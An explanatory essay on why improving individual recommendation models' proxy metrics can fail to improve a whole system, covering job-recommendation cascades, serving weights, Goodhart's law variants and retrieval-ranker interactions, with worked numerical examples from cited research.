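# Why improving the proxy metrics of individual recommendation models can fail to improve the whole system

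## How a recommender is built from several models, and what it is meant to achieve

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large collection, the few items one person will see, such as the next posts in a social feed, the films on a streaming service's front page, or the vacancies at the top of a job site. Most large recommenders are chains of models. Different engineers train the models, often towards different targets, and the user sees only the final output. An engineer can therefore make one model measurably better and leave the user no better off, or even worse off.

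Job recommendation is a good example because it has an unusually clear purpose, which is to get people into jobs. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) use it throughout *From Models to Systems*. Most of them worked at LinkedIn, and the design they describe is close to an industry standard. They list Meta, Microsoft, X, Snapchat, Pinterest and Spotify among the companies that have said or suggested that they use a variant of it.

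### The path of one request

According to *Learning to Retrieve for Job Matching* (Shen, Juan and colleagues, 2024), LinkedIn has tens of millions of job listings and more than 65 million job seekers a week, too many for a detailed model to score every listing for every visitor. When a software developer opens the site, the platform therefore starts with a retrieval stage, which quickly and fairly crudely cuts the millions of listings to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. One way to do this is to match standard terms such as job title, skill and location. Another is to turn the person and each job into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and fetch the jobs whose embeddings are closest to the person's.

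Slower models then score the remaining jobs. Each of these scoring models predicts one outcome for each job, such as the probability that the developer clicks on it or applies. The platform multiplies each prediction by a number called the serving weight for that outcome. It then adds up the results for each job and sorts the jobs by their totals. The scoring models and the serving weights together make up the ranker.

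Engineers call such a pipeline a cascade. Each stage passes only its top items to the next. *Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2025) explains that models that rank well tend to need more computation, so a cascade runs the least demanding models on every item and the most demanding ones on the few that remain. LinkedIn's job search ranker has to score about 3.15 million items per second across all its traffic, according to *MixLM* (2025), a LinkedIn paper on making that step more efficient. A system with exactly that capacity would need more than three seconds to score ten million listings for a single visitor, even if it served nobody else during that time.

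The number of stages varies. *On Ranking Consistency of Pre-ranking Stage* (Gu and Sheng, 2022) describes an advertising system at a large Chinese e-commerce company with an extra middle stage that narrows thousands of ads to hundreds. Companies have so far mostly used language models within the cascade, although some have tried replacing the whole cascade with a single model. For example, the job search described in *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) still retrieves candidates first and then uses a small language model to reorder them.

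A ranker can't recommend a job that the retrieval stage left out, so the size of the candidate pool matters a good deal, and outsiders often don't know it. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, LinkedIn's published description of its ranking doesn't give the pool size at each stage. Without those sizes, readers can't use a model's accuracy at judging pairs of people and jobs to work out which jobs a person could have reached.

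### The serving rule, and two jobs

Hsu and colleagues write the last step as a formula. Let f₁, …, f_K be the scoring models (K is usually ten or fewer) and let α₁, …, α_K be the serving weights, all of them positive. For a person x, the platform shows the retrieved job j with the largest value of

α₁f₁(x, j) + α₂f₂(x, j) + … + α_K f_K(x, j)

Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, since doubling all the weights doubles every total and doesn't change their order. Other systems combine predictions differently, such as one described by Gu and Sheng that multiplies the predicted click probability by the advertiser's bid.

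In an invented example, a site lists two jobs with an apply button beside each title, so people can apply without opening the full listing. Job A has a glamorous title at a famous company. The developer will click on it with probability 0.9 and apply with probability 0.2. Job B is duller but suits the developer's background, with a click probability of 0.3 and an application probability of 0.7. The serving weights are 0.68 for clicks and 0.32 for applications.

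Job A scores 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.676

Job B scores 0.68 × 0.3 + 0.32 × 0.7 = 0.428

So the platform shows A, which is probably the wrong job if its goal is hires. Suppose one application in ten leads to a hire at either employer. A hundred developers like this one would produce two hires if they all saw A, and seven if they all saw B. Both scoring models may be exactly right about both jobs. The problem is the weights, so a more accurate click model would not fix it. If the two weights still add up to one, B ranks above A once the click weight falls below about 0.45.

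Engineers can train and check a scoring model on logged data, but Hsu and colleagues point out that the retrieval stage and the serving weights need feedback from live users. Companies usually get this feedback from A/B tests, experiments that assign users at random to two versions of a system and compare how the two groups behave. Some teams adjust the weights by trial and error, while others use Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses the results so far to choose which weights to try next.

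Platforms change their weights often, according to *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the Knight First Amendment Institute's analysis of the ranking code Twitter released in 2023. Twitter had already updated its weights file once by the time the analysis came out. In August 2026 the company, by then called X, published the parameters that weight its signals as part of a much larger release, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

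### Training loss, offline metric, proxy metric, north star metric

When engineers report that a recommender "improved", they may mean any of four things.

The training loss is the quantity a computer reduces as it adjusts a model. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) built job recommenders with the French public employment service and trained one of them on past hires. Their loss penalised the model whenever it did not score the job a person had been hired for above another vacancy by a set margin. Job seekers don't care about that margin, but a computer can reduce the loss step by step.

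Engineers judge a finished model with offline metrics, which they compute on stored data. Two common ones in this field are AUC and recall at k. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen item that was clicked higher than a randomly chosen item that was not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Recall at k is the share of the right items that appear in the model's top k. For Bied and colleagues, the right item was the job the person was actually hired for, and k ranged from 10 to 100. They could not train on recall at k directly, because it changes only when a vacancy crosses the kth place, so most small changes to the model leave it unchanged and give the training procedure no signal to follow. The loss they trained on was therefore already a proxy for the offline metric, even before the system recommended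 any jobs.

A proxy metric is an easily measured quantity, such as clicks, that an organisation uses in place of its goal. A gain in an offline metric may produce a smaller gain in the proxy. In *PAIR* (2026), LinkedIn engineers replaced the embedding behind the retrieval stage of Premium Browsemaps, a feature that recommends people. Their offline retrieval metric, which looks at the top 100 candidates, rose substantially. In the A/B test, the click-through rate, which is still only a proxy, rose by 7.5%. The engineers attributed the smaller effect to the ranker and the product's other constraints, which filter the candidates that retrieval supplies. The two metrics measure different things, so the sizes of their gains can only be compared loosely.

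The north star metric is the measured outcome that an organisation treats as closest to its goal. For a job site, the natural choice is the confirmed hire, which Shen and colleagues define as a member who moved to a new company by applying through a LinkedIn job. This still falls short of the goal, because a confirmed hire counts the same whether the new job makes the person happy or miserable. Utility is how much good a recommendation does the user, whether or not anyone measures it. Bied and colleagues argue that job recommenders should aim at the job seeker's expected gain, and that hires capture only part of it.

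A platform may also have more than one goal. LinkedIn's system, as Shen and colleagues describe it, runs two flows side by side. One covers all jobs, and its retrieval stage selects those the member is likely to engage with, which the engineers measure by applications. The other covers promoted jobs, for which employers pay by the click, and its retrieval stage uses past confirmed hires to select jobs the member is qualified to do. A further model blends the two lists into the single page that the member sees. The two retrieval models have different objectives, and neither directly maximises hires.

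### Why platforms use proxies at all

Even if hires are what matters, it is hard to train and test everything on them because so few are recorded, as the French experiments show. In the first, in 2022, Bied and colleagues showed ten vacancies each to 18,947 job seekers, or 189,470 recommendations. Under the algorithm that drew the least response, people clicked on 4.2% of the recommendations and applied to 0.45%. Even at those rates, the experiment would have produced about 8,000 clicks and 850 applications, but it recorded only three hires, too few to compare the algorithms.

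In the second experiment, in 2023, the same reference algorithm led to 0.42 hires per thousand recommendations. That is far above the rate in the first experiment, a gap that may have as much to do with how the employment service records hires as with what job seekers did. But take the higher figure. A common rule of thumb for A/B tests asks for about 16p(1 − p)/d² observations of each version, where p is the starting rate and d the difference that the experimenters want to be able to see. To detect a 10% improvement in a click rate of 4.2%, they need about 36,000 recommendations per version. To detect a 10% improvement in a hire rate of 0.42 per thousand, they need about 3.8 million. (The rule treats ten recommendations to one person as independent, which flatters both numbers.)

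Hires also come late. A click arrives within seconds, but a hire follows weeks of applications and interviews, and by then the listing has usually closed. Shen and colleagues report that jobs open and close on LinkedIn every day, and that more than half of job seekers return within ten minutes of a session at least once a month. A recommender that waited for hires would have no feedback from the earlier session when they returned.

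Hires are also noisy, because they depend on the employer and on who else applied, neither of which the recommender controls. The French records come from caseworkers and can miss hires that happen outside the employment service, so the researchers supplemented them with employers' official declarations of new hires.

Job recommenders in industry mostly predict something other than hires. According to a comparison by Bied and colleagues, CareerBuilder's recommender predicts applications, LinkedIn's predicts applications and saved jobs, and Indeed's predicts clicks and applications. Economists who test job recommenders with public employment services more often target hires, usually by recommending occupations or firms instead of individual vacancies.

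Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful as a measure once people make it a target. A click on a job listing may be decent evidence that the job suits the person, as long as nobody optimises for clicks. Once a ranker is optimised for clicks, listings like job A rise to the top, employers learn to write more of them, and a click becomes weaker evidence of a good match. The law describes a tendency, which formal accounts of proxy failure make more exact. It is not a reason to abandon every proxy, since a platform that ignored clicks and applications would have almost no evidence to work from in most weeks.

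### Who owns the stages, and what fairness means here

Companies often give retrieval and ranking to different teams, mainly because they are different kinds of engineering. Retrieval teams deal with memory, search indexes and response times, while ranking teams build models that predict behaviour. According to Hsu and colleagues, a domain expert such as a product manager typically chooses which outcomes to track, hypothesising that each is a proxy for the metric the expert has to improve. Dividing the work lets each team test a change without waiting for the others. *PAIR*, for instance, changed retrieval and held the ranker fixed, but acknowledged that optimising the two together might bring larger gains.

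This division also gives each team its own metric to improve. A retrieval team may tune for recall on clicks while the serving weights favour applications. Gu and Sheng report that engineers commonly judge each model in the middle stage by its own AUC, before anyone combines its output with the rest.

Work on fairness has tended to follow the same lines. User-side fairness concerns the people who receive recommendations, and item-side fairness concerns the people or things recommended. The same person can be on either side. For example, a job seeker is a user when browsing vacancies and an item when a recruiter searches for candidates. Hsu and colleagues consider only user-side fairness.

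Auditors can check fairness at the level of a single model or of the whole system. Model-level fairness means that one model performs equally well for different groups, for example that the click model has the same AUC for women as for men. Hsu and colleagues cite audits at Twitter, Microsoft and LinkedIn that compare groups on such measures. System-level fairness means that the whole system's final recommendations lead to equal outcomes across groups, such as equal rates of confirmed hires. A platform could pass a model-level check and still fail a system-level one. For example, if men mostly want jobs like A and women mostly want jobs like B, the click model could be equally accurate for both groups while the formula that uses its predictions shows A to everyone.

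Whether better individual models make a better recommender depends on three things. The first is whether the proxy metric tracks the north star metric, and still does once the system optimises for it. The second is whether the stages fit together, so that the ranker can use what retrieval passes on. The third is whether the combined system is still fair when each model is fair on its own.

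## Theory: why pushing a proxy up can stop helping, or start to harm

When a recommender's scores are proxies for utility, the effect of choosing the highest-scoring items depends on how the proxy is wrong. In the mildest case that theorists have worked out, utility rises by less than the proxy. In the worst, the user ends up worse off than with no optimisation at all.

### Selection error

Suppose that each item's proxy score is its utility plus an independent error, and that both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If a platform scores 1,000 such items and shows the one with the highest score, that score will be about 4.6 on average, but the item's expected utility is only about 2.3. The top-scoring item usually has a large positive error as well as high utility, and because errors vary as much as utilities here, error makes up half of the winning score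 on average. The best item in the pool has a utility of about 3.2 on average, so the platform gets nearly a third less utility than it could have.

It still does far better than showing an item at random, which would give an average utility of 0. Choosing from a million items instead of a thousand would raise the expected utility to about 3.4. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern "benign" because the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the highest scores falls towards zero. They show that this holds even if the error depends on the goal, as long as both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error.

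*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to handle, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the example, the correction is to halve every score. This makes the forecasts accurate on average but leaves the order of the items unchanged, so the platform shows the same item as before. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a click rate based on 20 views needs a larger correction than one based on 20,000.

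Selection error also affects engineers who choose among models. A team that tries fifty versions and launches the one with the best offline metric should expect a smaller gain in live use than in offline tests, even if the metric's only fault is noise. This shortfall doesn't show that the proxy has begun to do harm, which would require a fault other than noise.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

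Pushing a proxy up can stop helping, or start to harm, when the proxy omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses content recommendation as its example. A designer cares about four attributes of a feed: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The designer's utility is their sum. Attention and screen space are limited, so the model requires the squares of the four attributes to add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer settles for a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality.

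Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the feed starts high in diversity and well-being, as a chronological feed might. The table shows one path an optimiser could take from there, raising the two measured attributes together.

| Point on the path | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Slack used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
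| Best possible feed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start the squares add up to 80, so there is room to improve the measured attributes without lowering the others. Doing so raises utility from 16 to about 19.5. After that, every gain in revenue or engagement quality requires lowering diversity and well-being. Utility still rises for a little longer, because an attribute uses more of the budget per unit the higher it already is, and the measured attributes are still the lower pair. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes equal 5. Beyond that point, the losses in diversity and well-being exceed the gains in the measured attributes, and utility falls to about 14.1, below where it started. A team that watched only the proxy would miss this decline, because the proxy rises throughout.

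Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results about proxies that increase with every attribute they include but omit at least one. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Utility also eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set, which loosely means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. In the table, the lowest possible value is zero, so the loss stops at 14.1.

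Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because, even when it holds, a floor can prevent the harm. If the feed in the table had started at 2 on all four attributes, with a utility of 8, maximising the same proxy would have raised its utility to 14.1. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can fail in those cases too.

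Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. When it holds, maximising the proxy misses the best outcome, as in the table, where it ends 5.9 short of the ideal. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. When it holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing would.

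Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The starting feed in the table, with a utility of 16, does not meet this condition, because a feed with no diversity could still reach 17.3 if the other three attributes were high. The optimiser still makes the feed worse, because it lowers diversity and well-being together. Whether or not the condition holds, a platform with a good feed has more to lose from a narrow proxy than a platform with a poor one.

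As Neth points out, these results concern the long run, and without further assumptions a team that has just raised its click rate by 1% can't use them to work out how close it is to the peak.

The harm depends on the optimiser being free to reduce attributes that the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to hold those attributes fixed, which would end the path in the table at 19.5. Their next remedy is to keep changing the proxy. The designer includes the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of budget, lets the optimiser run briefly, and then chooses again. This guarantees improvement only if the optimiser works slowly enough between updates and never wastes resources. If it might destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Combining the two remedies works best, because the feed converges on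 the ideal if the proxy always includes the attributes with the highest and lowest utility per unit of budget and the rest stay fixed.

Neth doubts that anyone could carry this out. The designer would have to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests watching whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stopping when they get worse. For a recommender, this would mean tracking a slower outcome, such as retention, alongside the fast proxy. That helps only if the slower outcome is itself a fair guide to utility.

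*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more extreme argument for restraint, about highly capable AI systems in general. Under its conditions, a system that perfectly optimises a fixed, flawed objective does worse than one that acts at random, while a suitably limited optimiser produces valuable results. The paper assumes a huge space of possible outcomes, nearly all of them close to worthless. A ranker that reorders existing posts can do much less damage.

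### Rare, very large errors

The distribution of a proxy's errors matters even when the proxy omits nothing in particular. In an invented example, a site has 1,000 videos whose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy scores are exact, except that a logging fault adds a large random amount to ten of them, regardless of quality. If the site promotes the top 100 videos by score, their average utility is about 0.91, because 90 of them are the best of the accurately scored ones. If it promotes only the top ten, it gets the ten faulty ones, whose average utility is 0.5, no better than picking at random.

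El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this effect in general. They write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. How the goal changes as selection on the measure becomes more severe depends mainly on the discrepancy's tail, meaning how quickly larger discrepancies become less likely. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimising the measure doesn't help the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

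With independent normal errors, they find only a very weak version of the law, in which the correlation between measure and goal fades extremely slowly. With exponential errors, which have a somewhat thicker tail, selecting on the measure helps up to a point if the goal has a maximum, and then the expected goal levels off. Power-law errors are worse, because doubling the size of an error only divides its probability by a roughly constant factor, so huge errors stay fairly common. The expected goal then rises, peaks and falls back to where it would have been with no selection. If goal and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the thicker tail. When the errors have the thinner tail, the measure becomes more reliable at high values.

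El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with thick-tailed errors, a measure with a correlation of 0.9 with the goal may be safe only for selecting roughly the top half of the candidates. Under their rough rule, selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A recommender that shows ten items out of a million is far more selective than that. But the rule comes from cases where the goal has a maximum. In one of their examples where the goal has no maximum, harm began only at around the top one in four million.

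The harm is also limited as long as the errors are independent of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that, if the error's tail is sufficiently thicker than the goal's, extreme selection brings the expected goal back to its ordinary average, which is no better or worse than choosing at random. The result can be worse than random only if the errors favour bad items. If the logging fault had struck the ten worst videos, the top ten would have been worth almost nothing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of this kind in which the expected goal falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal. Clickbait might have a similar effect on a real platform if the items with the most inflated click rates are also among the least useful.

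El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a small recommender in which each piece of content is a single number. Users are most satisfied by content close to their current preference, which drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on the goal, but the setting with the highest measure scored 986. The satisfaction formula rewards near-exact matches very heavily, which makes such a gap easier to produce, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the example as compelling evidence about practice.

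Independent errors stop causing harm if their tail is thin enough compared with the goal's. A platform can sometimes thin that tail itself. In the video example, no error-free score can exceed 1, so discarding every score above 1 would make the top ten nearly perfect again.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort failures like these by cause. They call selection error regressional, because choosing high scores also means choosing high errors, and consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric. The logging fault is also regressional, although in their simple model errors are normally distributed, so selection never stops helping.

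In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. The four-attribute feed is an example. Utility rises with the proxy until the proxy reaches 10, after which it no longer does. Engineers would see no sign of this change in data from the ordinary range. *Embedded Agency* similarly argues that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

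Causal failures come from the intervention itself. If a job site cuts its application form to a single click, applications will go up even though the jobs suit people no better. An application then becomes a weaker sign of fit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender also has a causal element, because its recommendations change the preferences it is meant to satisfy.

The adversarial variant requires someone else with a different aim, such as the employers who imitate job A's title. The models in this section mostly omit such people, so the problem may be worse than they predict on platforms where sellers, advertisers or creators compete for position.

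The categories overlap but call for different responses. Discounting noisy scores helps with regressional error but not with the one-click form, where the platform has to change the proxy or account for its own intervention.

### Audiences with mixed tastes

The models so far give each item or feed a single value. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) studies what happens when users value the same item differently. The platform shows two items per visit, and the user picks one or neither. In the main numerical example, a popular item has a utility of 1 for everyone, plus some random variation. A niche item has a utility of −1 for most users, but (1 − p)/p for its fans, who are a small share p of all users. This makes its average utility across all users zero. If 5% of users are fans, the item has a utility of 19 for each fan.

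Engagement is the probability that the user picks anything. When the platform shows two popular items, engagement is 84.5% and the average utility of a visit is 1.86. If the platform replaces one of them with a niche item, engagement among non-fans drops to 75.5%. Fans almost always pick the niche item, but their engagement was already 84.5%, so it can rise by at most 15.5 percentage points. With 5% fans, average utility rises to about 2.3, but overall engagement falls to about 77% because it counts every pick equally, however much the user values the item.

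Over many visits, the platform could learn who the fans are and gain engagement by showing them niche items. But to learn this, it must first show niche items to everyone. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement should show only popular items forever. The threshold depends on how much the platform values future visits. If each visit counts 1% less than the one before, the inequality in their proof gives a threshold of about 0.6% of users.

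The proposed policy forces some exploration. It first shows every user one popular and one niche item. After each choice, it updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan, and drops the niche item once that estimate falls below the initial share p. For a platform with the same patience and very rare fans, this policy raises utility by 53.4% and lowers engagement by only 0.12%. Even for a platform that cares only about the current visit, utility rises by 29.3%, though engagement falls by 10.6%.

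The size of the utility gain depends heavily on the model's setup. Because the average value of niche items stays at zero, fans must value them more as fans become rarer. When fans make up 0.6% of users, a niche item is worth more than 160 times as much to a fan as a popular one. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother range of tastes, in which the platform knew none of the utilities in advance. Engagement and utility still conflicted when niche tastes were lopsided enough. The more general lesson is probably that the platform can explore with little loss, because it has two slots to fill and many visits in which to use what it learns.

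The conflict would disappear if the platform knew each person's tastes from the start. It would show niche items to their fans and popular items to everyone else, which is best for both engagement and utility.

### Users who consume more than they want

The arguments so far assume that people choose what is good for them when they see it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops that assumption. It models a user with an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. The platform in the model aims to maximise the user's utility but can observe only how long each session lasts.

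The reflective side gets an average value v from each item and gives up 1 unit of value from doing something else. After each item it still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, it would like to leave, but each item has a probability r of appealing to the impulsive side, which then moves straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality moreishness. Every extra item costs the user 1 unit of time and brings no benefit. For a user who visits at all, this gives:

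expected utility = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − r/(1 − r)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + r/(1 − r)

With v = 1.5, q = 0.8 and r = 0, the average session lasts 5 items and has a utility of 2.5. Suppose the platform then changes its content and the average session lengthens to 7 items. If the new content holds the reflective side's interest for longer (q of about 0.86), utility rises to 3.5. If it is only more moreish (r of about 0.67), utility falls to 0.5. The platform sees the same increase in session length in both cases.

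If the platform keeps raising r, sessions reach 7.5 items and the user's utility falls to zero. If it raises r further, the user's reflective side decides that the site isn't worth visiting, and engagement collapses without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when the platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

They don't conclude that moreishness is always bad, since gripping content may also be better. In this example, if v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in r, utility climbs from 2.5 to 3.5 as r rises to 0.5, then declines. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only until r reaches 0.5.

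Without the impulsive side, r is zero and longer sessions generally mean happier users, though Kleinberg and colleagues note exceptions. If v fell to 1.1 while q rose to 0.9, sessions would double to 10 items but utility would fall to 1, because the user would be spending longer on content barely worth the time. Return visits are more informative than session length in this model, because the reflective side decides whether to come back. But a return visit shows only that utility is above zero, which is true of both the user who gets 0.5 and the one who gets 3.5.

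Some proxies go up because users are unhappy. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a social network in which people ask for a new contact only when an existing one has treated them badly. Engagement is the number of contacts replaced, so recommending uncooperative people produced the most engagement. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement usually left the network worse off than recommenders trained to promote cooperation.

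Users may also deliberately change their behaviour to get better recommendations. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends Kleinberg and colleagues' model to people who know that the algorithm is learning from them. Someone who wants calm music while working can refuse to play a favourite but distracting singer, and put up with some silence now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali finds that this works only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the rest get whatever maximises engagement. Users can need to look very far ahead, but much less so if the platform gives them a slightly inconvenient way to object, such as an extra click that has no other purpose.

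## Theory: why well-trained stages can make a poor pipeline

A platform that could measure utility exactly, without proxy metrics, might still recommend the wrong items, because a retrieval stage and a ranker that each work well alone can perform poorly together.

### Two places to lose a good item

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, study pipelines in which several retrieval models each propose one item and a ranker shows one of the proposals. They judge a system by its regret, which is the reward it loses by showing the chosen item instead of the best one available. For a single recommendation, regret has two parts:

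regret = (best item overall − best item retrieved) + (best item retrieved − item shown)

The first difference is retrieval regret, which arises when the best item never reaches the ranker. The second is ranker regret, which arises when the ranker receives a better item than the one it shows.

Suppose the developer's utility for the two jobs from earlier is 0.2 times the click probability plus 0.8 times the application probability. Job B is then worth 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62, and job A is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34. A retrieval stage that keeps only the most clickable job sends A to the ranker and loses 0.28 of utility. No ranker can recover that loss, because B isn't on its list. If retrieval sends both jobs but the ranker still uses the serving weights of 0.68 and 0.32, the site also shows A and loses 0.28. This loss is ranker regret, and new weights would remove it.

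So the value of a change to retrieval depends on the ranker. While the ranker keeps its old weights, adding B to a list that contains A gains nothing. Removing A from a list that contains both would gain the full 0.28, but a retrieval team that tunes for recall on clicks would count that as making retrieval worse.

Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, proves that if the ranker always picks the best candidate, engineers should choose the retrieval model whose list contains the most valuable single item. If a proxy score ignores that item's value, then for any retrieval model it doesn't rank first, there is a case where that model is the only right choice and the top-scoring model loses the maximum possible reward. This happens when all the reward is on one item that only the rejected model retrieves. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a sensible score, such as recall,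 comes near it.

*Generalization Error Bounds for Two-stage Recommender Systems with Tree Structure* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the split for systems with one right answer per user. If retrieval misses the right item 40% of the time, and the ranker picks wrongly in 30% of the remaining cases, the system is wrong 40% + 30% × 60% = 58% of the time. A perfect ranker would only reduce this to 40%.

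Retrieval can lower its miss rate by passing a longer list to the ranker, but the ranker then has more wrong items it could choose. On one of Zhang and colleagues' two datasets, the system's accuracy fell from 65.0% with 40 candidates to 56.1% with 120. An engineer who looked only at recall would probably have preferred the longer list, because a longer list is normally more likely to contain the right item.

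By the same arithmetic, adding a retrieval stage can improve accuracy as well as speed. If a ranker is wrong half the time when choosing from the whole catalogue, but only 30% of the time when choosing from a short list that contains the right item, then adding retrieval makes the system more accurate as long as retrieval misses the right item less than about 29% of the time.

### A ranker can mostly train alone

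Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to keep their total regret below a certain bound, even if an adversary chooses the situations they face. One of them is LinUCB, which predicts each item's reward with a linear formula and adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that it tries items it has little data on. Hron and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that a ranker with this guarantee keeps it inside a pipeline. Ranker regret compares the item shown only with the best candidate on the list, and no retrieval stage can supply worse lists than an adversary could. The ranking team can therefore train its model without accounting for the retrieval stage. If the ranker's bound is close to the best achievable, most of the system's remaining regret comes from retrieval.

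The guarantee applies only to the reward the ranker learns from, so if that reward is clicks, the problems described in the previous section remain.

It also applies to rankers that keep learning from the lists they receive. Many platforms instead train rankers on stored data, which may not resemble what retrieval will send. Zhang and colleagues' upper bound on the ranker's error includes an extra term for this mismatch. They tried to remove the mismatch by training the ranker only on examples in which retrieval had found the right item. With 40 candidates, the system's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 65.7% on one dataset and from 35.2% to 35.6% on the other, so training the ranker without regard to retrieval had lowered accuracy only slightly in these tests. The method discards every example in which retrieval missed the right item, and they found that it typically helped only if retrieval had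 found more than 10% of the right items.

### A retrieval model can't safely train alone

When a retrieval model covers only part of the catalogue, engineers commonly train it either on all the data or only on data about items in its own pool. Hron and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that either method can leave the system with a permanent loss, and that each can succeed where the other fails. Their proof uses examples small enough to follow by hand.

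Both examples use linear models. The ranker has every feature of every item, but the two retrieval models, P and Q, have to be fast, so they use only two features. P's pool contains only item 1, so P always proposes it. Q chooses among the rest.

In the three-item example, the items have average rewards of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Q uses two features, which are (0, −1) for item 1, (1, 0) for item 2 and (0, 1) for item 3. Q multiplies each feature by a learned number and adds the results, so its prediction for item 1 is always the negative of its prediction for item 3.

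If engineers train Q only on its own pool, this doesn't matter. Q correctly predicts 1/2 for item 2 and 1 for item 3, and proposes item 3. If they train it on all the data, Q can't predict both item 1 and item 3 correctly, because predicting 1 for item 3 would mean predicting −1 for item 1, which is worth 1/4. The prediction for item 3 with the smallest squared error is (1 − 1/4)/2 = 3/8. That is less than 1/2, so Q proposes item 2. The ranker then chooses between items worth 1/4 and 1/2, and the system loses 1/2 on every recommendation.

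Training a retrieval model on its own pool can be the wrong choice, as it is in the four-item example. The average rewards of items 1 to 4 are 3/4, 1, 1/6 and 7/8, and Q's pool contains items 2, 3 and 4. In Q's features, items 1 and 2 are now identical, and item 4 is their exact opposite.

| Item in Q's pool | True average reward | Prediction, trained on own pool | Prediction, trained on all data |
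|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.88 | −0.06 | −0.29 |

When Q trains only on its own pool, items 2 and 4 push its estimate in opposite directions and nearly cancel out, so Q proposes item 3, the worst of the four. The ranker then shows item 1, worth 3/4, and the system loses 1/4. When Q trains on all the data, item 1 shifts the estimate in item 2's favor, because item 1 is also good and looks the same as item 2. Q then proposes item 2, the best item.

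Training on all the data gives the right answer here more or less by luck, and it makes Q's predictions worse. Q's average squared error on the items in its own pool is about 0.59 if it trains on those items alone and 0.62 if it trains on all the data. An engineer who compared the two versions by this error would launch the one trained only on Q's pool, which proposes the worst item.

More data wouldn't help, since both examples assume unlimited data on every item. Hron and colleagues also construct a case in which the system learns only from the items it shows, and both methods fail, each on a different item. They can make either method succeed by adding a third retrieval model that always proposes the item that method misses.

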